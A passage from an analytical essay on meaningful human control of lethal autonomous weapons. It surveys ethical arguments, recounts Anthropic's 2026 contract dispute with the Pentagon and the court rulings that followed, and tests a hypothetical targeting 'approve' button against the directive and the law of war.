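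Defenders of the American wording also object to the word "control". They think the test should be whether the weapon carries out human intentions. A homing missile that follows a moving launcher gives its operator less direct control than an unguided rocket, but is more likely to hit what the operator chose. This is a good argument when the person has identified the target correctly. But it barely addresses who should identify the target, and precision doesn't help if someone has mistaken a school for a military building.

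The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that people who work inside these systems may not keep real moral agency. The system sets the pace, turns people and places into data, and presents decisions as items to process. After months of this, an operator may come to see the world in the system's categories. The operator could then have full formal control but no longer ask whether to attack the target at all. If so, demanding meaningful human control could make matters worse by legitimizing a process in which nobody really exercises judgment.

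The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" fits this description. The Israeli personnel who trusted human officers more than software fit it less well, as do the West Point cadets, who followed only a small share of wrong advice. But those experiments lasted minutes, and Schwarz is concerned with what happens to people over months. Researchers could test part of her claim by measuring how often the same reviewers question a target in their first week and in their twentieth. If she is right, better screens won't be enough, and the remedy would be to limit which decisions the systems shape.

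Some philosophers draw almost the opposite conclusion and defend weapons with nobody in or on the loop, at least in some settings. The simplest argument is that armed forces should use whichever arrangement wrongly harms the fewest people. People misjudge targets when they are tired or afraid, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Where a machine makes fewer such mistakes and a person would only add delay, requiring human approval leads to more deaths.

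The conclusion follows if the comparison is right, but the comparison is hard to make. It requires error rates for people, machines and both together, in the conditions of the attack and against an enemy who is trying to fool them. These figures are easiest to get for missile defence at sea and hardest for attacks in a town. Some opponents would reject the argument even with perfect figures, because they think it is wrong in itself for a machine to select a person to kill when no human has considered that person's case. This objection doesn't apply to a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles, so the two sides may agree on more weapons than their public statements suggest.

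*Meaningful Human Command*, by Hepworth and co-authors, looks for a middle position in which people keep command of the mission without controlling each action. Commanders already work this way with subordinates they can't watch but hold responsible for the results. This is a better description of how a fast-moving force might work than a rule that somebody must approve every step.

Delegation to people is safe partly because subordinates understand the purpose of their orders, can refuse unlawful ones and may face punishment. None of this is true of a weapon that receives settings. An assessor who accepts the idea of command should therefore ask for more evidence before activation, such as tests of how the weapon interprets ambiguous orders and what it does when it can't report back.

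Much of the disagreement is about whether a person must judge each target or only a class of targets in a defined place. A commander can judge a class of targets an hour ahead, but to judge each target, a person must see it shortly before the attack. Requiring a judgment on each target better protects crane trucks and surrendering crews from attack, but a ship under attack from several fast missiles could not meet that requirement.

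### The attempt to set limits by contract

In early 2026, Anthropic sought assurances in its contract that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It said today's models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, AP reports. The Pentagon later told a court that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

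On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a California court struck down one in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The court found that the law did not require hostile intent and that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its advocacy.

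Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the request and argued that the Pentagon had decided first and found reasons afterwards. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The remaining designation is in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

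The courts were deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, not whether autonomous weapons are lawful. The limit Anthropic wanted was stricter than the directive, which allows such weapons after review. But it would not have applied to a system whose reviewer has 20 seconds per target, because a system that waits for a person's click is not fully autonomous. The June memo makes similar limits harder to obtain. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

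Governments and suppliers each have a reasonable case for setting such limits. Elected governments answer to voters and courts, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work. But a supplier may know best where its model fails, and a government that overrides the supplier's objections still has to deal with the failures.

### Testing an approve button against the texts

Suppose a system shows a reviewer one boxed vehicle, the label "rocket launcher", a score of 0.91, and an image that is 40 minutes old. The reviewer has four minutes to decide. If the reviewer presses "approve", a munition circling nearby hits the vehicle 60 seconds later. A "cancel" button works until 10 seconds before impact.

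Because a person uses the button to select the individual vehicle, the weapon probably counts as semi-autonomous under the directive, provided it has no mode in which it attacks without approval. If so, it needs no senior review, which is one of the main checks on whether the button works. The directive's general requirements for the interface still apply, but the three officials who conduct such reviews will not verify that anyone has demonstrated the interface in practice.

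Changing what the button approves would change the weapon's category. Choosing a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, counts as operator selection under the directive, but choosing a general class, such as every tank of one model, does not. If the button read "approve all launchers in the valley", the munition would choose its own targets and the weapon would be autonomous, even though the screen could look almost the same.

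| Requirement | What the button establishes | What the assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects the target (directive) | A person chose this vehicle, and a log can record who | Proof that the munition cannot switch to another vehicle on the way |
| Operators understand the interface (directive) | Very little, since "approve" could mean "the label is right" | Trials in which operators say beforehand what a press will do |
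| Feedback and deactivation (directive) | Nothing | A display of the munition's status, and tests of "cancel" under jamming |
| Appropriate human judgement (directive) | An opportunity to use it | Results with inserted errors at four minutes per target |
| Verify the target (law) | Nothing about what the vehicle is | The sources, a newer image if feasible, and the second most likely label |
| Weigh civilian harm (law) | Nothing | Who is near the vehicle now, and what the attack would achieve |
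| Cancel if the facts change (law) | Nothing | Somebody watching after approval |
| Training against automation bias (declaration) | Nothing | The share of wrong labels that trained reviewers reject |

The cancel button leaves 50 seconds, which is probably enough time, since the supervisor in the earlier example needed an average of 28. But the reviewer may spend those seconds on the next target, which appears as soon as the reviewer presses "approve". If nobody else is watching the munition's video, a bus could stop beside the truck without anyone noticing in time to cancel. The armed force could assign a second person to watch each munition until impact, or hold back the next target for a minute. This reviewer has a new target every four minutes, so the extra minute would reduce the number of targets per hour from 15 to 12.

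The age of the image is a more serious problem. A truck can travel a long way in 40 minutes, so the reviewer is approving an attack on a vehicle that may no longer be there. If the munition can send back a live picture before it attacks, getting one is clearly feasible, and the force would find it hard to explain why the reviewer did not see it. Labelling the button "Attack this vehicle now" would also be easy and would remove any doubt about what the reviewer is deciding.
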